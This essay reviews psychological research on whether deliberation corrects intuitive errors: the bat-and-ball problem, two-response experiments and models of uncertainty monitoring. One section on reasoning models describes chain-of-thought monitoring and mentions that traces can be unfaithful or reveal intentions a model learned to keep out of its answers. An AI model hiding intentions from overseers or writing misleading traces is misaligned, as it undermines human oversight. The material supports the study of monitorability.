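# Does Deliberation Correct Intuition? The Evidence from Psychology and Its Use in Overseeing Reasoning Models

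## Intuition, deliberation and the written reasoning of AI models

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking, intuition and deliberation, which popular writing calls System 1 and System 2. Intuition produces an answer quickly and with little effort, as when an educated adult is asked for half of $100. Deliberation is slow and effortful, and it draws on working memory, the small store in which a person holds information while using it. Multiplying 17 by 258 in one's head takes deliberation because one has to remember the first partial product while working out the next. For decades, a leading view in psychology held that deliberation catches and corrects the errors of intuition. That view now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some AI models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and the people who oversee these models read that reasoning to find out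 what the models are doing.

The distinction between intuition and deliberation is ancient, but its modern form grew out of reasoning experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans and Stanovich (2013), two of the psychologists who developed it, define it by very few features in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Intuitive processes are autonomous, meaning that they run on their own once triggered, and they do not need working memory. Deliberation needs working memory because it involves supposing things, which means holding a possibility in mind separately from what one believes. Evans and Stanovich treat the other features people associate with the two (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, biased and correct) as typical but not part of the definition. They consider it a fallacy to blame intuition for every bias and credit deliberation with every right answer. They also gave up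 the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich had coined in 1999, because the labels suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, whereas intuition covers many unrelated processes.

In the classic account of how intuition and deliberation interact, which Evans named "default-interventionist", a problem first brings an intuitive answer to mind. Deliberation may then find a fault in this default answer, hold it back and work out a better one. If deliberation never starts, the default becomes the person's answer. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, argues that people normally monitor their intuitions only laxly because they prefer to avoid thinking hard. He uses the idea of one system monitoring another as shorthand for a prediction about what happens when something disrupts deliberation. For instance, people who are busy keeping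 several digits in memory are much more likely to blurt out whatever comes to mind.

The account also predicts that, on problems where intuition misleads, right answers should take longer, come more often from people of high cognitive ability, and become scarce under time pressure. Early studies confirmed all three predictions. De Neys (2023) reports in a review of the field, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, that the later evidence is weaker. In one of the largest studies, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation evidently helped, but people achieved most of their accuracy without much of it.

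The logic is also circular. If people start deliberating only when their intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, they must already have deliberated to notice the conflict. De Neys reviews the usual fixes and finds that most of them only move the problem elsewhere. In a rival account, both kinds of thinking run side by side from the start. This avoids the circularity, but people would then spend effort on every trivial question and have to hold back a fast answer until they had a slow one to compare it with.

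### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration of the default-interventionist account is a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People have to work out the ball's price, and almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. Psychologists call this answer a lure, which is a wrong answer that a problem is designed to bring to mind first.

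Write b for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs b + 1.00, and the two together cost 1.10:

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The lure, 10 cents, cannot satisfy both conditions of the puzzle. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the total is $1.10, as required, but the difference is only 90 cents. A bat price of $1.10 would give the required difference of $1.00 but bring the total to $1.20.

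Forty-seven of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got the puzzle wrong. Kahneman concludes that these students never checked their answer, but they may have checked it against a misreading of the question. Without the words "more than the ball", the bat costs $1.00 and 10 cents is correct. The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes a test of this idea in an unpublished draft by Meyer, Spunt and Frederick, who asked people to recall the puzzle. Ninety-four percent of those who had answered 5 cents recalled it correctly, compared with 61 percent of those who had answered 10 cents. The wrong answer could as easily have caused the misremembering as resulted from it. Still, someone who has misread the puzzle can add $1.00 and 10 cents, find that the sum matches the stated total, and stop. The post also quotes someone thinking aloud in a different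 study who voiced doubt and restated both conditions accurately but still settled on 10 cents.

The puzzle is the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) as a short measure of how readily people resist a first impulse. In the second item, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting wrong answer is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days, and people must work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting wrong answer is day 24. Among 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, 33 percent solved none of the three items and 17 percent solved all of them. The average number solved ranged from 0.57 at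 the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Frederick thought that the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind first even for people who end up right. One reason was that people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margins of the test sheets, and never the reverse. Another was that people who answered 10 cents thought the puzzle was easier, guessing that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. The crossed-out answers prove that some people correct themselves, but not how many, because a person who thought of 5 cents straight away leaves no mark.

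People can also reach the right answer without slow algebra. Adding the ball's price to the bat's gives 110 cents and subtracting it gives 100, so the bat's price must be halfway between, at 105. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* reports that its author, after long practice with ratios and exponential growth, found the lures in the widget and lily-pad items unappealing from the start but still struggled with the bat and ball. A test score that seems to show reflection may therefore reflect trained intuition. It may also reflect skill with numbers, which the test requires too, as Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*.

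### Four functions of deliberation

De Neys (2025), in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, divides deliberation into four activities: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. Whether deliberation corrects errors depends on which of these a person is doing.

Response control means holding back an answer one is inclined to give. Suppressing "10 cents" avoids an error but doesn't supply the right answer. Control produces a right answer only if the person already has a better one in mind or finds one afterwards, and it can also hold back an answer that was right. The 2020 article *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* argues for a simpler mechanism than active suppression, in which deliberating takes time and the dominant response fades during the delay. If so, the effect on accuracy depends on whether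 the dominant response was wrong.

Generation means working out a new answer, usually by following a rule step by step. To multiply 220 by 30, a person multiplies 22 by 3, keeps the 66 in mind and appends two zeros to get 6,600. Solving the bat-and-ball problem with an equation works the same way. People who say that thinking corrects mistakes have this function in mind, but it corrects them only if the person knows a suitable procedure and carries it out without error.

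When people justify an answer, they look for an argument for one they already have. If they find an argument, they keep the answer, which entrenches the error if the answer was wrong. Justification can correct an answer only as a by-product. De Neys notes that someone who finds no argument may lose confidence in the answer and start thinking again. Justification is still valuable in itself, however. In three experiments reported on a poster, Beauvais (2024) had people solve problems either under time pressure or at leisure and then explain their answers with no time limit. In two of the three, deliberation improved the explanations of correct answers, as people who had reached the right answer at leisure were more likely to cite the correct principle than people who had reached it in a hurry.

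In its general psychological sense, regulation is control over whether to keep thinking, how much effort to spend, and what to spend it on. A person who expects trick questions and reads each one twice is regulating before any answer has come to mind. Regulation affects errors only indirectly, by determining which of the other functions gets the effort, and that choice need not favor accuracy. In a commentary on De Neys's model, Sirota suggests that a reasoner might weigh the effort of correcting the default answer against the effort of justifying it, and conclude that the effort is better spent on justifying it.

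How long a person thinks does not show which of these activities they were doing. Someone who sits silently over the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes may be working out an equation or looking for reasons why 10 cents must be right.

### How a model writes its reasoning

An observer has more evidence of how AI models reason, because the models write their reasoning down. A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the program passes the whole text so far, including the user's question, through a fixed stack of computing layers and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one token based on these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. A page of writing takes hundreds of these steps.

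A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before it gives its answer. This text is called its trace, or chain of thought. The model generates both the trace and the answer one token at a time, so the whole trace is part of its input when it begins the answer.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves through the layers in one direction only. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, when the model writes a token that enters the first layer in the next round. If a calculation needs more successive steps than its layers can perform, the model must therefore write intermediate results in the trace. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a model might write "2b = 0.10" and then use that line to do the division.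 Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the trace as a form of working memory, the same resource that Evans and Stanovich use to define deliberation in people.

The parallel has limits. A person's working memory is private, and their later account of it is a separate product, whereas a model's trace is the workspace itself and can be read. But the trace doesn't show the large amount of computation that goes into each token, and a model can answer many questions without a trace.

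Developers produce reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which trains a model through reward. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum, and writes a trace and an answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the tokens in both more probable in similar circumstances. In the pure form of the method, no one grades the trace. A habit such as trying a second approach or rechecking a line becomes more common if it tends to precede correct answers. Because this training doesn't directly reward a model for making its trace look respectable, a trace may, according to Korbak and colleagues, reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions of the model's own workings either, so a trace can contain false or irrelevant sentences without penalty if the answer is correct.

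In practice, some developers also reward traces for being short or for keeping to a certain style. Training that shapes the answers can also shape the traces, because the same network writes both.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether deliberation corrects intuition raises at least two questions about the answer a person reaches. People who rely on someone's reasoning usually have a third question, about the reasons for that answer.

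Further thinking often leaves the first answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. This is called confirmation. To measure it, researchers record the first answer using a two-response design, in which people answer a problem in a hurry and then answer it again without hurrying. De Neys reports that in such experiments, most people who end up with the right answer had already given it at the hurried stage.

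Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy, and can even reduce it. Suppose that 100 people answer a question twice. Twelve go from wrong to right, which is correction, five go from right to wrong, and three swap one wrong answer for another. Twenty people have changed their answers, but the number of right answers has risen by only seven. The gain in accuracy is the share of people who go from wrong to right minus the share who go from right to wrong.

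The reasons a person states for an answer may not be what caused it. Suppose someone remembers from a magazine that the ball costs 5 cents, says so, and then writes out the equation as the reason. The answer and the algebra are both correct, but the answer came from memory. Building reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds is rationalization, or confabulation if the person sincerely believes the false account. It is equally possible for a bad reason to be the true cause. A person who says "10 cents, because $1.10 is a dollar and ten cents" has very likely reported what led to the wrong answer.

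For models, the third question concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states what in fact produced the answer. The model's layers may have fixed the answer before it wrote the first line of reasoning, even though the trace appears first on the page, so researchers have had to devise tests of faithfulness. A user who only wants correct answers can ignore the question and count how many are right, but it matters to an overseer who reads traces for signs of misconduct. The overseer needs monitorability, the degree to which someone can tell what a model is doing from its trace or from other evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models can do more and more without writing anything down.

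## How often a second look changes a person's first answer

The two-response design records everyone's first answer as well as their final one, so researchers can measure how often people correct themselves, which they could not do from the crossed-out answers on Frederick's test sheets.

### The procedure

Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the design in 2011. They only asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, so some may have stopped to think anyway. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, added a deadline and a memory task to prevent this.

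The researchers used two kinds of problem. In a base-rate problem, people might read that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers and that one participant, Person L, was strong, then choose whether L was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The word "strong" suggests a boxer, but L is more likely to be an engineer because there are 199 engineers for every boxer. In a syllogism, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" don't imply that "roses are flowers", but people are tempted to accept the conclusion because it is true. Half of the problems had a tempting wrong answer like these, and the rest were controls in which the tempting answer was correct.

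When the experimenters applied both constraints, each problem went as follows:

1. Four dots in a three-by-three grid appear for two seconds, and the person memorizes the pattern.
2. The problem appears one sentence at a time. Once the last sentence and the question are on the screen, the person has three seconds to click on an answer.
3. The person rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. In most later studies they also pick the dot pattern out of four alternatives at this point, which frees their memory for the second answer.
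4. The same problem returns with no time limit, and the person answers it again.

Researchers set the three-second deadline by timing a separate group of 52 people as they read the problems and clicked on an answer at random, without solving them. This took 2.9 seconds on average for the base-rate problems and 2.6 for the syllogisms, so a three-second deadline leaves the average reader almost no time to think. Memorizing the dots occupies working memory, which deliberation needs. Researchers discard a person's answers to any problem on which that person missed the deadline or misremembered the dots, since they may have been deliberating.

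### Four outcomes and three measures

A person's first and second answers can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The person may correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one for a wrong one. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the person has usually confirmed the first answer, although someone choosing among several options can also swap one wrong answer for another.

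Bago and De Neys summarize the outcomes with the non-correction share, which is the proportion of right final answers that were already right the first time:

non-correction share = right-right / (right-right + wrong-right)

Suppose that 100 people solve a problem twice. Seventy are wrong both times, 8 go from wrong to right, 20 are right both times, and 2 go from right to wrong. Three calculations are possible:

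non-correction share = 20 / (20 + 8) = 71%

correction rate among those first wrong = 8 / (70 + 8) = 10%

net gain = 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points

The non-correction share is the proportion of people with the right final answer who also had it at first, here 71 percent. Only 22 of the 100 people were right at first, though the 71 percent is easily misread as the proportion of all people with sound intuitions. The correction rate covers only people who start out wrong, and here nine in ten of them stay wrong. A teacher deciding whether to tell a class to think again would want the net gain, because it also counts people who switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

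The three figures can vary independently. If nobody changed an answer, the non-correction share would be 100 percent even if few people were right. A high share is therefore not evidence that people reason well, or that deliberation would not help those who need it.

### What people did on the second look

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with about 100 people in each. The first only asked for a quick answer, the second added the deadline, the third used the memory task without the deadline, and the fourth used both. The results hardly differed between experiments. On base-rate problems with a lure, people were wrong both times in 57 percent of cases and right both times in 30 percent. They corrected a wrong answer in 10 percent and abandoned a right one in 3 percent. Of the final answers that were right, 75 percent had therefore been right at first, and for syllogisms the share was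 88 percent.

On the default-interventionist account, people often fail to deliberate, which would explain why many were wrong both times. It is harder to explain on this account why others were right both times. If people normally need deliberation to overrule intuition and solve a problem with a lure, they should rarely solve one in three seconds while remembering a dot pattern. De Neys concludes that it is a mistake to attribute right answers only to deliberation, because intuition can produce them too.

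Bago and De Neys (2019) then ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem itself, reported in *The Smart System 1*. Again, most people who ended up with the right answer had given it at first, rather than correcting a wrong one.

In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem, such as one about a building with 340 cats and dogs and 300 more dogs than cats. People gave a hurried first answer to each variant and then a final one. Thirty-eight people (61 percent) got both answers mostly wrong throughout. Another ten started with wrong answers, found the solution before the twentieth variant, and mostly answered correctly from then on. The remaining 14 gave the right final answer to the very first variant, but only five of them had also been right in their hurried answer. The other nine corrected a wrong first answer on at least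 that variant.

After one or two corrections, people in both successful groups usually gave the right answer at once. Someone who corrects an error on the first variant and then answers the other 49 correctly at both stages has a non-correction share of 98 percent, even though all 49 fast answers depend on that first correction. On the first variant alone, the share was only 36 percent, or 5 of the 14 people who solved it. A correct answer can therefore be credited both to intuition on the current variant and to deliberation on an earlier one.

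Researchers have also used this design with tasks that involve no mathematics or logic. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) studied semantic illusions, which are questions with a wrong word that people tend to overlook. For example, most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the man in the story was Noah. The researchers gave 100 people 20 trivia questions, half of them distorted in this way, and included the option that the question can't be answered as it stands. People had five seconds for the first answer. They chose the right option for 20 percent of the distorted questions at first and for 36 percent on reflection. The non-correction share was 46 percent, well below the figures for base rates and syllogisms.

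Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, used the Stroop task, in which people report the ink color of a color word, such as "red" printed in blue. Adults read so automatically that the word gets in the way. Participants first answered while holding six digits in memory, with 750 milliseconds to press one of four keys, and then answered again without constraints. When word and ink differed, 67 percent of first answers were right. When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 71 percent of the time (the non-correction share). Voudouri and colleagues also found that people who ended up with the right answer had often given it at first in the Flanker task, in which they report the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows that point the other way.

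The table compares results on problems with lures across these studies. The last two columns are calculated from the published outcomes using the formulas above. Beucler and colleagues calculated a share for each person and then averaged those shares, so their figures are somewhat lower than the outcome columns would give. The second row for semantic illusions comes from a repeat of the experiment with stricter constraints.

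| Task | Wrong-wrong | Wrong-right | Right-right | Right-wrong | Non-correction share | Correction rate among those first wrong | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 56.7% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 3.2% | 75% | 15% | 7 |
| Syllogisms | 48.1% | 6.0% | 42.3% | 3.6% | 88% | 11% | 2 |
| Semantic illusions, 5 seconds | 62.9% | 16.7% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 46% | 21% | 16 |
| Semantic illusions, 4 seconds | 64.2% | 22.5% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 28% | 26% | 21 |
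| Stroop | 5.5% | 27.2% | 65.4% | 1.9% | 71% | 83% | 25 |

The base-rate problems and the Stroop task have nearly the same non-correction share, but people corrected 83 percent of their first errors in the Stroop task and only 15 percent in the base-rate problems. This is probably because everyone in a Stroop experiment knows the right answer and only needs time to give it, while someone who picks the boxer in a base-rate problem may not see anything to fix. In every row, people moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, so a second look improved accuracy on every task, though very little on syllogisms.

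### Smart intuitors

According to the default-interventionist account, able people do better on problems with lures because they are better at correcting their first answers through deliberation. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, tested that explanation by measuring people's cognitive capacity and giving them two-response problems. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, capacity correlated 0.22 with the tendency to correct a wrong first answer and 0.44 with getting the first answer right. Able people were somewhat more likely to correct a wrong first answer, but they did better mainly because their first answers were more often right.

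Part of the difference between the two correlations may arise because people who are usually right at first have few chances to show skill at correcting errors. A common proposal for explaining the larger correlation is that people who have used a rule of arithmetic or probability often enough come to apply it without effort, as they do when they read a word. The participants who solved one bat-and-ball variant slowly and the next ones at once fit this proposal, but they were reusing a method they had found minutes earlier, while the proposal concerns skills learned over years of schooling.

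### Are the right first answers really intuitive?

Some hurried first answers may be guesses. Bago and De Neys offered only two options per problem, so a person who chose at random would be right half the time. Anyone who then kept a lucky guess would be counted as right-right, which would raise the non-correction share.

The control problems make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If everyone either guessed or followed the lure at the first stage, accuracy on the two types of problem would add up to 100 percent, whatever the mix of the two groups. Guessers would get half of each type right, while lure-followers would get every problem with a lure wrong and every control problem right. In the base-rate task, first answers were right on 33 percent of problems with a lure and 93 percent of controls, a total of 126. For syllogisms, the figures were 46 and 77 percent, a total of 123.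 Both totals exceed 100, so some people must have picked up on the right answer.

The same assumptions set an upper limit on the share of lucky guesses. If every error on the controls came from guessing, lucky guesses would account for about 7 of the 33 percentage points in the base-rate task and about 23 of the 46 in the syllogisms. So the 88 percent share for syllogisms, the highest in the table, is also among the least certain.

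Guessing accounts for fewer correct answers when there are more options. In Beucler and colleagues' study of semantic illusions, people chose among four options and were right both times in 19 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent if they had chosen at random. When people got a distorted question wrong at first, they chose the tempting answer 86 percent of the time, whereas random errors would have landed on it about a third of the time.

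A person might also repeat a first answer to seem consistent, which would hide corrections. Both of the newer studies checked this by having a separate group answer only once, without time pressure. In the Stroop task, this group got 93.2 percent right when word and ink differed, and the two-response group got 92.5 percent right on its final answers. Across all the trivia questions, the one-response group got 63.9 percent right and the two-response group 64.9 percent. Giving an early answer evidently did not make people's final answers less accurate.

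It is harder to rule out that people deliberated before giving their first answer. No theory specifies how many seconds intuition takes, only that it is faster than deliberation, and Bago and De Neys acknowledge that their reading test is a practical substitute for such a threshold. A deadline set at the average reading time also leaves fast readers some time to think. In the syllogisms, both premises had been on the screen for a while before the three seconds began, so people could start thinking about what followed from them. The base-rate problems gave people less opportunity to do this because the numbers appeared together with the question.

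Bago and De Neys reply that if hidden deliberation produced the right first answers, tighter constraints should have made right-right answers rarer, and they did not. In the base-rate task, right-right answers made up 27 percent of cases when people were only told to be quick, and 33 percent when they had to meet a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. In the syllogisms, they rose from 35 to 50 percent.

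The semantic illusions gave the opposite result. Beucler and colleagues repeated their experiment with four seconds instead of five and a harder pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. The non-correction share fell from 46 to 28 percent, and corrections now outnumbered right first answers. Final accuracy on the distorted questions barely changed, from 36 to 34 percent, but more of the people who answered correctly needed the second stage to do so. One explanation is that some of the "intuitive" answers in the first experiment had involved a little deliberation. Another is that the stricter conditions interfered with reading, but accuracy on first answers to the undistorted questions fell only from 89 to 86 percent, which suggests that most people could still read and understand the questions. Some first answers were still right under the stricter conditions, but the non-correction share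 depends on where the experimenter sets the deadline.

The share also depends on which data the experimenter keeps. In the Stroop study, people missed the deadline on 36 percent of the trials in which the word and the ink color differed. Voudouri and colleagues discarded the missed trials, which may have been the ones where people needed to deliberate. When they included those trials and counted every missed first answer as wrong, the share dropped from 71 to 47 percent. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since some of those people would have been right, so the true figure is probably in between.

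Researchers can also drop the deadlines and ask people to think aloud. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, review studies that did this with reflection problems, and the results conflict. In one study of the Cognitive Reflection Test, most people who answered correctly voiced the right answer from the outset, and many who gave the lure kept it even after reflecting. Two later studies used a verbal version of the test, with questions such as what to light first in a dark room with one match, an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood (the match). In these studies, most right answers came after reflection and most lured answers came without it, as the default-interventionist account predicts.

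The type of problem may explain part of the conflict. In think-aloud research that the philosopher and cognitive scientist Nick Byrd's group conducted, the proportion of right answers given without reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem, as Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. That problem is famous, so some people who solve it quickly may remember the answer. In Raoelison and De Neys's study with 50 variants, 26 of the 62 participants said they had seen the original before, and 17 of those could give its solution, but leaving them out did not change the study's conclusions.

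Response times are weaker evidence. *Slower is not always better* (2017) found that people took longer to give the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem than to give the lure, 10 cents. They may have first thought of 10 cents and then corrected it, or they may have gone straight to the algebra and never considered 10 cents. According to Ball and Richardson, the study found no such difference for the other two items of the test.

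Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's 2023 paper on the bat-and-ball problem covers 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants. Byrd notes that it leaves them unconvinced that most right answers are intuitive. They accept that some people solve the problem without reflecting, but they dispute how often this happens and what those people are doing when it does.

The second doubt applies beyond the bat-and-ball problem, since people can give a fast right answer without understanding the principle behind it. In the base-rate problems, a person could succeed by always choosing the larger group. Ball and Richardson describe four experiments in which the experimenters added a sentence that made the group sizes irrelevant, for example by stating that the psychologists had interviewed two lawyers and two engineers, whatever the size of the original groups. Many people still used the original numbers.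 If people rely on group sizes even when they are irrelevant, their right answers on the standard problems are weaker evidence of sound statistical intuition than they appear to be.

### Where a second look helps more

Problems with lures have one right answer, and people either find it or don't. But when people estimate an unknown quantity, a second answer can be better than the first without being right, and there is usually some way to improve a wild guess.

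In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) asked ten students questions such as how many people in Dhaka use smartphones. The students had 30 seconds for a gut feeling, then eight minutes to work out a better figure with a calculator and Google. The experimenters made sure the answers weren't directly available online, so the students had to break each question into parts, for instance by looking up Dhaka's population and guessing what proportion owns a smartphone.

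The second estimate was closer to the truth in 63 percent of cases. First estimates were typically about 15 percent of the true value and second estimates about 85 percent, although overestimates and underestimates cancel out in these averages. Some elaborate calculations produced figures more than 10,000 times too high. Errors were smaller overall on the second estimate, but the improvement was statistically significant only after the experimenters corrected for misread questions and typing mistakes.

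The students also had new information, not just more time. One of them guessed that Dhaka had 10,000 smartphone users, then raised the figure after looking up the city's population, which is in the millions. An experiment by Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, which Salikutluk and Jäkel cite, comes closer to testing thought alone. People's second estimates improved when the instructions encouraged them to break the question into parts, which worked better than telling them to assume that their first answer was wrong and estimate again.

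In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024), Meyer, Attali and colleagues gave 4,407 people an eight-item reflection test of problems with lures, with no deadline. After several other tests, they told participants which items they had missed, showed them their wrong answers and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9.

The improvement with a second chance is larger than people usually manage unprompted, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the net gain in a two-response experiment. People could revise only their wrong answers, so nobody could lose a point by abandoning a right one. They also no longer had to notice their own errors, so Meyer and colleagues expected the second-chance score to behave more like a score on an ordinary mathematics test. As they expected, it predicted numerical skill better than the first score had, and it was a worse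 predictor of performance on non-mathematical trick questions.

People missed 5.3 items on average and fixed 1.2 of them, or about 23 percent. They left the other 4.1 wrong even though they now knew their first answers could not be right.

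## What makes people check an answer, and why checking can fail

In Meyer and colleagues' second-chance test, the experimenters told people which answers were wrong. Outside such experiments, people usually have to decide for themselves whether to check an answer, and they mostly go by how the answer feels.

### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense of how likely it is to be correct. In their two-response experiments, she and her colleagues asked people how right their first answer felt. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reports that people who felt sure spent little time reconsidering and rarely changed their answers, while those who felt unsure thought for longer and changed their answers more often.

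The feeling is an unreliable guide to accuracy because it depends heavily on fluency, which is how easily an answer comes to mind. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment in which people saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, and then judged a proposed solution. People accepted solutions that appeared after 50 milliseconds more often than those that appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were correct. People also expect pronounceable anagrams to be easier, but the pronounceable HIWEN is harder to unscramble than HNWEI (both make "whine"). People's general trust in their intuition seems to be no better a guide. When Leach and Weick tested how well people picked up hidden rules from letter strings and profile pictures, that trust did not reflect how well their intuitions performed.

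A lure is designed to come to mind easily, so it tends to feel right. Even when it doesn't, the person may not check. Some people settle for an answer that feels only fairly right, and others don't care enough about the problem to put in more effort. People also lower their standards as they work on a problem. Early on, they usually give an answer only if they are confident in it, but later they accept answers they would have rejected at the start. In some experiments, people ended up giving answers they were only 20 percent confident in, even though they could have answered "I don't know".

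If a feeling of rightness keeps people from checking, weakening that feeling should make them check more. In a review that Ball and Richardson summarize, the psychologist Białek uses this idea to explain why people sometimes reason better in a foreign language. Białek suggests that people using a foreign language are less sensitive to the feelings that normally make an intuitive answer seem right, so they think more about problems with lures. The evidence for this is still limited.

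### Whether people notice the conflict

Researchers study whether people notice a lure by comparing a problem that contains one with a near-identical problem that doesn't. De Neys and colleagues did this with the bat-and-ball problem in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). Their control version left out the words "more than". As reprinted in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, a magazine and a banana together cost 290 cents, the magazine costs 200 cents, and the question is what the banana costs. Subtraction gives the right answer here, 90 cents.

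PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers* reports that 98 percent of participants solved the control version and 21 percent solved the standard one. People who fell for the lure were much less confident in that answer than in their control answer. They had used much the same subtraction both times, so something about the standard version must have bothered them. Ackerman and Thompson report more generally that people take longer and feel less sure when a problem brings two conflicting answers to mind.

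These people were less confident than on the control version, but they may still have been quite confident. In studies by Mata that Ball and Richardson review, people felt about as sure of their wrong answers to reflection problems as of their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Irrelevant information can also make people doubt an answer. When experimenters made the group sizes in a base-rate problem irrelevant, people still hesitated and lost confidence if those sizes conflicted with the description of the person. The doubt evidently comes from a conflict between two cues, which doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

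Bago, Raoelison and De Neys tested how much people know about their error by letting them guess again after they had answered the bat-and-ball problem. In all three studies in *Second-guess* (2019), people who had answered 10 cents mostly guessed a smaller amount the second time. They didn't know that the ball costs 5 cents, but they could tell that 10 cents was too much. The invitation to guess again may have prompted some of them to think further, so the result doesn't prove that they knew this when they first answered.

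Mike Oaksford, in a commentary on De Neys, explains the smaller guesses differently. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 is a correct first step, but the remaining 10 cents is the price of two balls. On his view, a person who answers 10 cents has not yet divided by two. The answer feels slightly wrong because the work is unfinished, and the next guess is lower because the person half realizes that the 10 cents must cover more than one ball. If Oaksford is right, the lure is a step toward the solution, and the doubt can be explained without a competing intuition.

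### Two intuitions and a threshold

De Neys does explain the doubt by a competing intuition. In this model, a problem can bring two intuitive answers to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The strength depends mainly on how well practice has tied the answer to that kind of problem. The closer the two strengths are, the more uncertain the person feels:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

U is the uncertainty, and I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. Comparing the two strengths is itself intuitive, so a person doesn't have to deliberate to find out that they need to deliberate, which avoids the circularity in the classic account.

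To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.6 and someone reading the bat-and-ball problem has a strong intuition for 10 cents (0.9) and a weak one for 5 cents (0.2).

U = 1 − |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.3

This is below the threshold, so the person answers 10 cents without deliberating. In the control version, with the magazine and banana, only one answer comes to mind, also with a strength of 0.9, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The person is less sure of the lure than of the control answer, but still sure enough not to check. This matches the confidence ratings. Someone with the opposite strengths, 0.9 for 5 cents and 0.2 for 10 cents, would feel the same slight doubt and give the right answer at once.

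Now suppose that 5 cents has a strength of 0.7 for a person with more practice:

U = 1 − |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.8

This person starts to deliberate, and the result depends on how deliberation changes the strength of each answer. If the person suppresses 10 cents until its strength is 0.2, uncertainty falls to 0.5 and the answer is 5 cents. If the person instead finds an argument that seems to support 10 cents, and the strength of 5 cents drops to 0.4, uncertainty also falls to 0.5, but deliberation stops with the wrong answer. If the person looks for such an argument and finds none, 10 cents might weaken to 0.8, which raises uncertainty to 0.9 and keeps the person thinking.

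De Neys presents the formula as a first sketch and points out that two faint intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, although a clash between faint hunches hardly seems worth much effort. Multiplying U by both strengths might fix this, since it gives 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But the product is zero whenever either strength is zero, so a person with a single weak hunch, or no idea at all, would have no uncertainty and never start thinking. Those cases would need a separate rule. More fundamentally, unless researchers can measure the strengths independently, they can choose values afterwards to fit almost any result.

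Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that De Neys's model covers only part of what the feeling of rightness already explained. The model includes a measure of how unsure a person is, but people can also be certain that something is wrong, and it has no measure for that. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Botswana can still be sure that it isn't Edinburgh, and a firefighter may suddenly feel that everyone must leave a building. De Neys replies that a low feeling of rightness doesn't explain why a lure feels less right than the answer to a control problem. Something must lower the feeling, and he argues that it has to be a competing intuition.

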